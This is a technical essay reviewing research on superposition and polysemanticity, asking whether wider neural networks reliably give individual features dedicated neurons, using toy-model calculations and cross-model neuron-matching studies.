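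Giving feature k its own dimension leaves room for one feature fewer, so the network has to drop the least important feature it stores. This lowers the network's loss by p²/6 times the importance of feature k. It also raises the loss by p/3 − 5p²/12 times the importance of the dropped feature, which is the difference between ignoring that feature and storing it in a pair. The total loss therefore falls if feature k is more than (4 − 5p)/(2p) times as important as the dropped feature. At p = 0.01, this threshold is the 197.5 given earlier.

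The dropped feature is number 2m − k + 1, so with importance falling as 1/rank the condition becomes (2m − k + 1)/k > 197.5, or m greater than about 99k. The most important feature gets its own dimension at 99 dimensions, the tenth at about 990 and the thousandth at about 99,000. Each keeps its dimension at every larger width, because the least important stored feature only becomes less important as the network grows. So in this model each feature satisfies both the some-size and the every-larger-size reading, with "dimension" in place of "neuron". But only about 1% of the dimensions go to single features, however wide the network is. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, for example, 10 hold one feature each and the other 990 hold 1,980 features in pairs.

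That share depends heavily on how fast importance falls:

| Importance of the k-th feature | Dedicated dimensions, m = 1,000 | Dedicated dimensions, m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all, endless list | 0% | 0% |
| 1/k | 1% | 1% |
| 1/k² | 13% | 13% |
| 0.9ᵏ | 97.5% | 99.98% |

Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would go away with enough scale. Under these assumptions, it nearly does if feature importance falls exponentially, because only 25 dimensions hold pairs of features, however large the network. If importance instead falls as a power of rank, superposition does not recede with scale.

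The footnote's condition is also slightly too weak. An importance of 1 + 1/k isn't flat, but no feature is more than twice as important as another, so none would get its own dimension while the network still had features to add. Importance has to fall towards zero. Elhage and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they often imagine it does.

In the illustration, if there are finitely many features and all are equally important, no feature gets its own dimension until there are more than half as many dimensions as features. At exactly half, each dimension is shared by a pair of features, and each further dimension splits one pair. Every feature has its own dimension once there are as many dimensions as features.

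The figure of 99 is unreliable. Opposite pairs are common in trained toy models over a wide range of sparsity, but very sparse features pack more tightly. Five equally important features in two dimensions already form a pentagon at p = 0.05. Tighter packing would change the percentages, but we can't use the argument about pairs to calculate by how much.

### Large models with equal importance

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the flat case at a much larger size. They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. The model represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tested, but it represented all of them only above a critical width. Narrower networks dropped some features, even though all the features were identical.

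Guo and colleagues also prove that a network in which no stored features share a dimension is never optimal for sparse, independent features. Storing one ignored feature in the direction opposite a stored one brings a gain proportional to p and adds interference proportional to p². The proof still allows a mixture of dedicated and shared dimensions. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the toy model with many features, none of them privileged, and finds that the trained weights are statistically symmetric across features. This symmetry makes it unlikely that a favoured group of features has dimensions of its own.

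Real features also differ in how often they occur. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more of the available space and the rare ones were represented last. But the pair calculation suggests that frequency alone doesn't give a sparse feature its own dimension in this model. Errors on the feature must also matter more when it is present. Suppose feature 1 has its own dimension and feature 2 isn't represented, and let them be active with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Storing feature 2 opposite feature 1 adds p₁p₂/3 to the loss and removes p₂/3 − p₂²/4. If feature 2 is rare, this lowers the loss unless feature 1 is active almost all the time, because feature 2 seldom interferes with feature 1.

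### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give an account that isn't limited to pairs. Their central quantity is a feature's capacity, which Shi and colleagues show equals the dimensionality defined earlier. Each corner of a pentagon, for example, has a capacity of 2/5, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so the network has a limited total to divide among them.

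A capacity of 1 doesn't guarantee that the network represents the feature well, because a tiny column at right angles to the others also scores 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) sensibly recommends checking the column's length separately, but its example is flawed. In the example, a tiny column overlaps two large ones and scores 1 only because the paper's formula leaves out a normalisation. Under the formula given earlier for dimensionality, the same column scores almost zero.

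Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a limited amount of capacity among features to minimize the loss. A feature's marginal return is how much the loss falls when that feature gets a little more capacity. If two features have fractional capacities and one has a higher marginal return, moving some capacity to it lowers the loss, so at the optimum all features with fractional capacities have the same marginal return. A feature gets a capacity of 1 if its return is still above that common level when it has a full dimension, and 0 if its return is below that level even for the first small amount of capacity.

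Sharing also requires diminishing returns to capacity. If each increase in a feature's capacity is worth more than the last, it's best to concentrate capacity, and every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues examine, sparse inputs produce diminishing returns and dense inputs produce increasing ones.

One model has a complete solution. Its task is to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer squared terms than there are features. The solution depends on the kurtosis κ of the feature values, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. Features share dimensions only when κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution. In that case, features with vᵢ above a threshold λ each get a full dimension, the network ignores those with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1), and the rest share dimensions. The threshold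 λ falls as the network gets wider. For features that are active 1% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, κ is 180 and the upper threshold is about 90 times the lower one.

If vᵢ falls as 1/rank, these formulas imply that about 22% of dimensions go to single features at any large width. The share in the pair illustration was only 1%, though the two models also define importance differently. In neither model does the share grow with width. If all N features are equally important, each gets a capacity of m/N, which reaches 1 only when there are as many dimensions as features. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, a single feature is certain to get a full dimension if it is about ten times as important as each of the others. With 500 dimensions, it only needs to be twice as important.

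The Anthropic toy model behaves less smoothly. Scherlis and colleagues found a large region in which a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because of opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, some features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other, but this did not happen in five dimensions. The pair calculation would predict both results. Six features fit into three dimensions only as three pairs, so giving one feature its own dimension means dropping another, which requires an importance ratio of 197.5 at p = 0.01. In five dimensions, the network needs only one pair, which it can form from two of the less important features.

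*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) later used an analytical model to apply the capacity account to neurons that recur across trained networks.

### From a dimension to a neuron

In the results so far, a feature gets at most a dimension of its own, which need not line up with a neuron. The basic toy model has no neurons in its compressed layer, because that layer is linear.

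Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which gives that layer neurons. In one version with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half the time. At activity levels between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features had their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. The extra ReLU doesn't help this model, which tends to work around it, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the nonlinearity. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons for the most important features again tended to stay monosemantic the longest as sparsity increased.

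These results agree with the theory about which features get neurons first. But both experiments varied sparsity at a fixed width, so they don't show features gaining neurons as a network grows. The absolute-value task also raises a small difficulty for the definition. Without superposition, the network uses one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values, so strictly each neuron is dedicated to half a feature. The theory also covers only sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions, whereas Shi and colleagues report that features can share neurons even when there are enough for every feature.

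A more basic limitation is that the experimenter supplies the list of features and keeps it the same at every width. This rules out by assumption the case where a wider network has neurons for individual breeds instead of a dog neuron.

Even with a fixed list of features, a network can give a dimension to a mixture of them. Elhage and colleagues tested pairs of features that are always active together, though with different values. When the network had room for only one direction per pair, it represented the sum of the two features but not their difference. If that direction were a neuron, the sum would count as a feature under the some-size reading.

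## Can a network with neurons to spare still share them between features?

The 2022 definition relies on the idea that networks share neurons between features because they have too few neurons. If that were the only cause, a network with more neurons than features would not share neurons.

A shortage of neurons is certainly one cause of sharing. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with eight hidden neurons to decide whether at least one of eight conditions held, where each condition required four particular inputs to be on. They then split every neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and pruned small weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. After equally long training, the original network was right on 78.7% of test cases. The split network reached 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random and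 99.4% when they kept each condition's inputs together. The gains were smaller for networks that started with more neurons. But splitting also limited each new neuron to half of the inputs, which by itself makes sharing difficult. A random split has only a 1 in 128 chance of putting all eight inputs of two given conditions in the same half.

### Equal losses, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied networks with more neurons than features. Their data had 512 features, each active in one input out of 64. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the original values. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. They counted the neuron as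 monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that fell just short of the cutoff. At lower rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. All these networks reached practically the same loss. So even a network with two neurons per feature can share neurons between features, just because training led to a different solution.

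The two kinds of neuron differ in their bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input before the ReLU. Because 512 features share only 64 numbers, a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up weak signals from others. A negative bias keeps the neuron at zero until the signal is strong enough that its feature is probably present. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1, low enough that no neuron fired, and slowly shrank them towards zero until neurons began to respond and learn. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with no increase in loss.

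This is a problem for any reading of the definition that depends on what training "reliably" produces. At a width of 1,024, nearly every feature has a dedicated neuron under one set of training choices, while many features lack one under another. The definition could specify the learning rate and starting biases, but someone would have to choose them. Jermyn and colleagues could judge their choices by counting how many known features ended up with neurons, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network. Picking whichever training method makes the neurons look monosemantic would bring back the circularity discussed earlier.

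One could instead choose the method that gives the lowest loss. Networks that started with negative biases did slightly better than the others when they had more than 512 neurons, and slightly worse when they had 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks share neurons between features to make up for having too few. This supports a version of the definition in which a feature gets its own neuron in the best possible network of a given width, whether or not ordinary training finds that network. For large networks, though, nobody knows how to find the best possible weights.

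Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons. Their number roughly matched the size of the input, with 65 for an input of 64 numbers, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons raise every output a little in proportion to the strength of its signal, which improves the estimates because even a weak signal might be real. Hundreds of other neurons in the same network contributed very little, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing. This does the definition little harm, because the features also have their own neurons.

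The features with two neurons raise a smaller difficulty. A ReLU's response has only one bend, so a single neuron that filters out weak signals can match strong ones only roughly. In one network, a pair of neurons together didn't respond to signals below about 0.4, rose steeply, and closely matched the true value above about 0.8. The second neuron in such a pair responds only when the feature is strongly present, so it isn't a redundant copy of the first. If this second neuron appeared reliably, the definition would count "strongly present" as a separate feature.

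### Collisions by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe a way for two features to end up on one neuron by accident. They call it incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary post about the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains it with a toy model much like the one from 2022:

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx)

The network has m neurons for n features, with m ≥ n. Row i of W, Wᵢ, holds the weights between feature i and the neurons. Every training input has exactly one active feature, and training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty makes the axes special, so the hidden units count as neurons even though the layer has no nonlinearity.

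The reconstruction error pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes it down by a fixed amount. Weights above a threshold of λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and the others shrink. As the feature becomes better represented, ‖Wᵢ‖ approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight remains. It usually belongs to the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

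Two features start out with the same favoured neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, as it does for opposite pairs in the 2022 model, so nothing pushes the two apart. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

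n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across that range matched the formula fairly well. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than n²/4 neurons, which is 16,384 for 256 features and 250 billion for a million.

A network can meet the definition even if some of its neurons are shared, because the definition considers one feature at a time. A given feature shares its neuron with probability of about n/(2m), which drops below 10% once there are five neurons per feature. Suppose "reliably" means in nine training runs out of ten. Each of the 256 features then passes at a width of 1,280 or more, even though a typical network of width 1,280 has about 13 polysemantic neurons. Mixtures fail the same test by a wide margin, since any particular pair of features shares a neuron in only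 one run out of 2,560 at width 1,280. Requiring recurrence across runs therefore works well against accidental sharing.

The remedy assumes that the number of features stays fixed. If wider networks represent proportionally more features, n/(2m) stays constant. With two neurons per feature, each feature would share a neuron in about a quarter of runs at any width, so it would fail the definition under both the some-size and the every-larger-size readings.

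The model also assumes that no two features are ever active together. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that sharing might disappear without this assumption, and the reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together. When an opposite pair does occur together, it produces errors, which creates some pressure during training to separate the two features. This pressure is weak for rare features, as in the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension, where the added loss from sharing was proportional to p².

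The post suggests splitting a shared neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise and training further. In this toy model, the noise would probably determine which copy each feature ends up on, so the two features would end up on the same copy about half the time. In a real network, it would also be hard to know which neurons to split, since neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

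### An objective that rewards sharing

In the cases so far, once neurons were plentiful, sharing them never gave a lower loss than not sharing them. Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but they still found polysemantic neurons.

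They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, of which exactly one is present at a time, and each has its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its loss is

¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is

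ln 2 ≈ 0.69

So the shared neuron is better. Under squared error the two arrangements tie, at 0.5 each.

The example generalises. With the best predictions, an on-off neuron that fires on a share q of the inputs lowers the cross-entropy by

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A neuron lowers the loss most when q, the fraction of inputs on which it fires, is one half. A neuron dedicated to a feature present in 1% of inputs lowers the loss by only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for one that fires on half of them, so giving a sparse feature its own neuron is a particularly inefficient use of that neuron.

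However, that example has only one neuron for four features, and the preference for sharing disappears when neurons are plentiful. Suppose one neuron fires on A and B and another fires on A and C. Both are on for A, only the first for B, only the second for C, and neither for D. The next layer can tell all four apart, so the loss can come as close to zero as you like, although neither neuron is dedicated to one feature. Three neurons dedicated to A, B and C do equally well, with none firing for D. Once there are three neurons, cross-entropy gives no reason to prefer either arrangement, so something else in training must determine which one the network learns. A penalty on activity would favour the dedicated neurons, since on average 0.75 of them are on for each input, compared with one for the shared pair.

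In the models where only one neuron can fire, the shared pair is impossible because A would activate both neurons, so perfect prediction requires a separate signal for each feature. Suppose exactly one neuron fires on each input, and there is an endless list of mutually exclusive features whose frequency falls as 1/rank². The best arrangement gives about half of the neurons to the most common features, one each, and the remaining features share the other half. As the network widens, every feature eventually gets its own neuron and keeps it, as the every-larger-size reading requires.

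The some-size reading has a more serious problem. Suppose A, B, C and D occur in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs. The best single neuron divides the inputs into two equal halves, which is only possible by grouping A with D and B with C. Every well-trained network with one neuron would make this division, so "A or D" could count as a feature even if features had to recur across runs. The reading therefore also needs a minimum network size, which moves it towards the every-larger-size reading.

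### Very wide layers

A network's behaviour as its width grows without limit depends on its parametrisation, the rule for how the starting weights and the learning rate change with width. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrisation, a common choice in theoretical work, a fixed number of training steps changes each activation in a layer of N neurons by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Each activation in a layer 100 times as wide therefore changes a tenth as much, and in the limit every neuron keeps the random response it started with. The network can still learn because each neuron's change reaches the output through a weight of size around 1/√N, which makes a contribution of around 1/N, and N such contributions add up to a change that doesn't shrink.

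Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that the standard parametrisation has a limit of the same kind, because the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/N to keep the output from blowing up. They also prove that other parametrisations can avoid this. They consider a broad family of parametrisations, excluding those in which training blows up or the network's output never changes. Each of the rest either lets the activations change by an amount that doesn't vanish with width or behaves like a fixed kernel, where the initial random responses determine how the network learns, but not both. Their maximal update parametrisation does the first. When they trained networks on word prediction, the NTK limit left the representations of American cities and states essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups.

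Under the standard parametrisation, networks of ordinary width do learn features, but a dog neuron found in them might be missing from much wider ones trained for the same number of steps. This is a problem for the every-larger-size reading but not for the some-size reading. Specifying a parametrisation under which networks learn features at any width removes this problem, but it doesn't guarantee a dog neuron. "Feature learning" in Yang and Hu's sense requires only that the activations change, and they may change without representing anything useful. Göring and colleagues trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on randomly shuffled ones, and two standard measures of feature learning did not distinguish the two groups.

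Yang and Hu also find that the activations in a very wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution at any point in training. If dog neurons make up a fixed share of that distribution, doubling the width roughly doubles their number. If their share is zero, widening the layer adds practically none. So in this limit a network has either unlimited dog neurons or practically none, rather than the single one that the phrase "a neuron" suggests.

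Finite networks also produce duplicate neurons. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained to fit the curve tanh(x). Each neuron computes tanh itself, so one would have been enough. When the starting weights were small, the neurons' weights ended up along two opposite directions, so nearly all the neurons were duplicates. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) lists dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as another cause of this duplication. In image classifiers, *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found that any large enough random group of neurons in the last hidden layer could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and that the groups differed only by independent noise.

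Duplicate neurons don't conflict with the definition, because each one can still be dedicated to its feature. But they use up the spare neurons, so a network can have thousands of duplicates while other features still share neurons. We therefore can't tell whether a network is "sufficiently large" by counting its neurons.

A wider layer may also spread information more thinly across its neurons. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared networks with 20 and 2,048 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. Both were right 99.0% of the time, and the wider one made finer distinctions, such as having a separate direction for 4s with a closed top. Yet the images its individual neurons responded to looked less like digits than those for the narrow network's neurons. This is what one would expect if extra width alone doesn't encourage features to line up with neurons. The remedy would again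 be a training method that does encourage this, such as penalizing activity.

Wide networks may not learn everything that narrow ones do. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, trained image and text classifiers at several widths and tried to reconstruct the neurons of one network as weighted sums of another's. Wide networks could not fully reproduce the neurons of much narrower ones, and even many narrow networks combined could not fully reproduce those of a wide one. The part of the narrow networks' neurons that the wide ones could not reproduce did not improve accuracy, so a defender of the every-larger-size reading could say that little of value is lost. But under the some-size reading, a property that only narrow networks represent would be a feature if it reliably had a neuron in those networks.

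### Neurons for single training examples

Spare neurons might also go to individual training examples, which would then count as features under the some-size reading. Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic trained the 2022 toy model to compress data with 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, into two dimensions. With few training examples, the feature directions formed no visible pattern, but the examples themselves sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one at each corner. With a large dataset, five of the features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the rest. Henighan and colleagues distinguish "single data point features", which serve memorisation, from "generalizing features".

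In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn varied the sparsity to find when networks switch from one kind to the other. They switched once the dataset was large enough to contain each feature about ten times, though the pattern was less clean with more dimensions. For a feature that appears with probability 0.001, that is about 10,000 examples. If the same rule held for text, a property found in one document out of a million would need about ten million documents. Any finite dataset probably contains properties too rare to meet this threshold.

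These networks memorised examples with an extreme shortage of dimensions, having only two. A wide layer would plausibly give each example its own neuron, since memorising an example lowers the training loss, but this is an extrapolation.

Requiring a neuron to recur across runs doesn't solve this if every run uses the same dataset, because the networks could all memorise the same examples. Unlimited data is a better fix, since no example then needs to appear twice. Alternatively, each run could use a fresh sample of the data, so that a neuron for an example found in only one sample would not recur.

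Neither repair removes examples that are repeated in the data. Jermyn also trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored four general features and, where it would normally have stored a fifth, the repeated example. Software licences and famous speeches recur in real text, however much of it one collects. The definition may well count such a passage as a feature. That seems reasonable, because a model that recognises the opening of a famous speech can predict the rest wherever it appears.

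## Do trained networks give more features their own neurons as they grow?

In the toy models, more features get their own dimension as the network grows, but most dimensions usually stay shared. Dravid and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the neurons of real language and vision models. Their study comes closest so far to testing the definition directly, because it counts neurons that recur across independently trained networks and tracks how that count changes as the networks grow.

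### Counting neurons that recur

To compare two language models, Dravid and colleagues run both on the same 10 million or so tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the activation of every MLP neuron. They then calculate the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most highly correlated neuron. They call the matched neurons "Rosetta Neurons".

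They paired models of similar size from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. The models range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For vision, they paired models that analyse images with models that generate them, up to 5 billion parameters. In both cases the number of recurring neurons, R, closely followed a power law in the total number of neurons, N:

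R = cNᵅ

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the constant c depends on the models. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many recurring neurons, so the recurring share falls to about a fifth of what it was. The number of recurring neurons rises about 7-fold if α is 0.5 and about 15-fold if it is 0.7.

If the power law held at every size, the number of recurring neurons would grow without limit, but almost all the neurons in a very large network would have no counterpart in other networks. This fits what Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022, that any given feature would get its own neuron in a large enough network, but that networks of every size would keep many features in superposition.

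Larger models have more neurons that could match by chance, so Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. In another control, they shuffled the text positions for one of two trained models, which kept each neuron's overall spread of activations but paired activations from different inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend. The exponent also seems to depend little on the matching rule, since it stayed in a narrow range when they accepted any two neurons that were among each other's k closest partners.

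The DINOv3 family of vision models was an exception, because the number of recurring neurons didn't rise steadily with model size, although it did for the earlier DINOv2. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this is why. If so, the number of recurring neurons depends on the training method as well as on model size.

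### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among features. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Each feature's isolation score, sᵣ, is measured on the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. It is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

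The network then chooses the scores to maximise

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a muddled feature brings more benefit than the same improvement to an already clean one. The best choice is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β). Dravid and colleagues treat a feature as having its own neuron if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. They set the threshold above 1, so that two features can't both claim the same neuron. The number of features over the threshold also grows as N^(1/β), so the observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

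For example, with β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3, a network with 10,000 neurons has a cutoff of about 101, and about 50 features pass the threshold. With a million neurons, the cutoff is about 1,001 and about 500 features pass. The score of the feature ranked 100th rises from 0.02, which is almost no isolation, to about 99. The feature then keeps its neuron at every larger size. Each feature in this model therefore satisfies the every-larger-size reading, even though the share of dedicated neurons falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

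In the pair calculation for the toy model, where a feature could use at most one dimension, the share stayed constant as the network grew when importance fell as a power of rank. Here, the share falls because the most important features keep absorbing capacity after they have their own neurons, which leaves less for the others. In the example with a million neurons, the top feature's neuron would need a variance on the order of a million times the background noise, which seems implausible. With a fixed cap on each neuron's variance, the same calculation makes the number of dedicated neurons grow in proportion to N. The model therefore shows one way the share could fall, but the observed power law isn't strong evidence that real networks work like this.

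Dravid and colleagues also tested the model in a simulation. They gave artificial neurons the predicted isolation scores, and their matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents. This supports using matching to find well-isolated features, but it doesn't test whether training distributes capacity in the predicted way, since the simulation assumes that it does.

### What a match says about dedication

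The definition requires a neuron that networks reliably have and that represents one feature. A match between neurons in different networks is direct evidence only that networks reliably have the neuron. Dravid and colleagues argue that a match also indicates that the neuron represents one feature, because different networks should mix features in different ways. If a shared feature accounts for three quarters of the variance of one neuron in each of two networks, and the remaining variance is unrelated, the neurons have a correlation of 0.75. If the feature accounts for half of the variance, the correlation is 0.5.

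But if both networks put cats and cars on one neuron, the two neurons could correlate almost perfectly. This could happen repeatedly if the data make certain pairs convenient to combine. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's closest partners without being very similar.

Dravid and colleagues therefore measured selectivity separately. In language models, they measured how strongly each neuron pushes the output towards each token in the vocabulary. Recurring neurons concentrated on fewer tokens as the models grew, while the other neurons were not very concentrated at any size. In vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most strongly, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for recurring neurons and fell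 for the others.

To check this method, Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would excite a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is reasonable evidence about strong responses but little evidence about what else might excite a neuron weakly. They also acknowledge that the answer depends on how finely one divides concepts, since a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

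The most convincing single case is a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that recurs in OPT and seemed to respond to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to select functions from a collection in six programming languages, stopping when they had as much code as the collection had in JavaScript. About 98% of the selected code was JavaScript. The texts that most activated a non-recurring neuron in the same layer suggested that it also responded to JavaScript, but selecting with that neuron gave only 9% JavaScript, barely better than the 6% from random selection. However, they had chosen the strongest candidate among the recurring JavaScript neurons, and the collection contained no ordinary prose, which might have shown that the neuron also responds to something else.

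The count can also miss dedicated neurons. Suppose two models each have ten copies of a dog neuron, some cleaner than others. Under the analytical model, every copy in one model correlates best with the cleanest copy in the other, so the ten copies produce only one match. Wide networks often contain duplicates, and if duplication increases with size, the share of recurring neurons could fall even if features don't share neurons more often.

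The count also doesn't track individual features. A larger model with ten times as many recurring neurons could have neurons for everything the smaller models represented, or it could lack many of the old ones. The kinds of text that excite recurring neurons in Pythia give a hint about which is true. In larger models, code and mathematics made up more of the strongest responses, and general prose made up less. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the shift isn't due to larger models seeing more code. But the total number of recurring neurons rises so much that the number responding to prose could have grown even while their share fell.

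### Following particular features

In an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did follow particular features across seven Pythia models of different sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as being in French, being Python code or naming a person with a particular occupation. For each property, they trained simple classifiers that used between one and 256 neurons. If a classifier with one neuron does nearly as well as one with 256, the property may have a neuron of its own.

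On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the trend varied a lot between properties. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some of the simplest properties of the text seemed to be more concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this last pattern comes from splitting. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, which a larger model might replace with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. This would be a real example of the invented case in which breed neurons replace a dog neuron. "Capital letters" would be a feature under the some-size reading but not under the every-larger-size reading, unless the general neuron returned in still larger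 models. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not show that a larger model has all of these narrower neurons. They also had only one model of each size, so they couldn't tell a reliable change from an accident of one training run.

The method can't easily distinguish splitting from superposition. If a classifier needs several neurons to recognise athletes, the athlete feature might be in superposition, or the model might have a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports, but most of them turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada. In principle, one can distinguish the two cases by checking which neurons are active together, since an athlete who plays one sport should activate only one of the sport neurons. That check fails when a concept combines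 several properties. For example, a living female footballer might activate separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, all at once.

They did find good evidence of superposition in the early layers. For the phrase "social security", they identified three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Together, their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A language has far more common phrases than a model has neurons, but at most a few of those phrases end at any one word, so phrases that share neurons rarely interfere with each other. Giving each property of this kind its own neuron would therefore have little benefit, even in a very large model.

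The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers, where single neurons responded to French text, Go code or patent documents. Even there, Gurnee and colleagues say they can't prove a neuron has one meaning, because that would require deciding exactly what counts as French, for example, and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions. A high score can also mislead. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. One could call this a neuron for headings in general, which is a sensible single feature but isn't the one they were testing for.

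A network can also have a neuron for French without depending on it much. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold, from roughly 12,000 to 524,000. We would expect this if French processing were spread across a fixed share of the neurons, but with only two sizes to compare, the similarity may be a coincidence.

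The effect of similar neurons can reverse as models grow. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) covers four models with between 0.4 million and 57 million transformer parameters. Removing neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action, hurt performance in the smaller models and improved it in the larger ones. Matching neurons by their activations alone would miss this reversal.

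### Averages over all neurons

Several studies have instead measured how interpretable or monosemantic the typical neuron is, and their results are less favourable to the idea that larger networks have cleaner neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to write short explanations of neurons in another. They scored each explanation by how well a simulator could use it to predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), more than 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the neuron's real behaviour, but the vast majority of neurons had no explanation that captured what they did.

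According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the scores for Bills and colleagues' neuron explanations "plummet" in larger models. But a neuron that responds to only one thing can also score low, if that thing is hard to describe in a sentence or the explaining model missed the pattern. Larger models may well have more neurons for subtle properties, so the scores could fall even if their neurons were no more likely to have several meanings.

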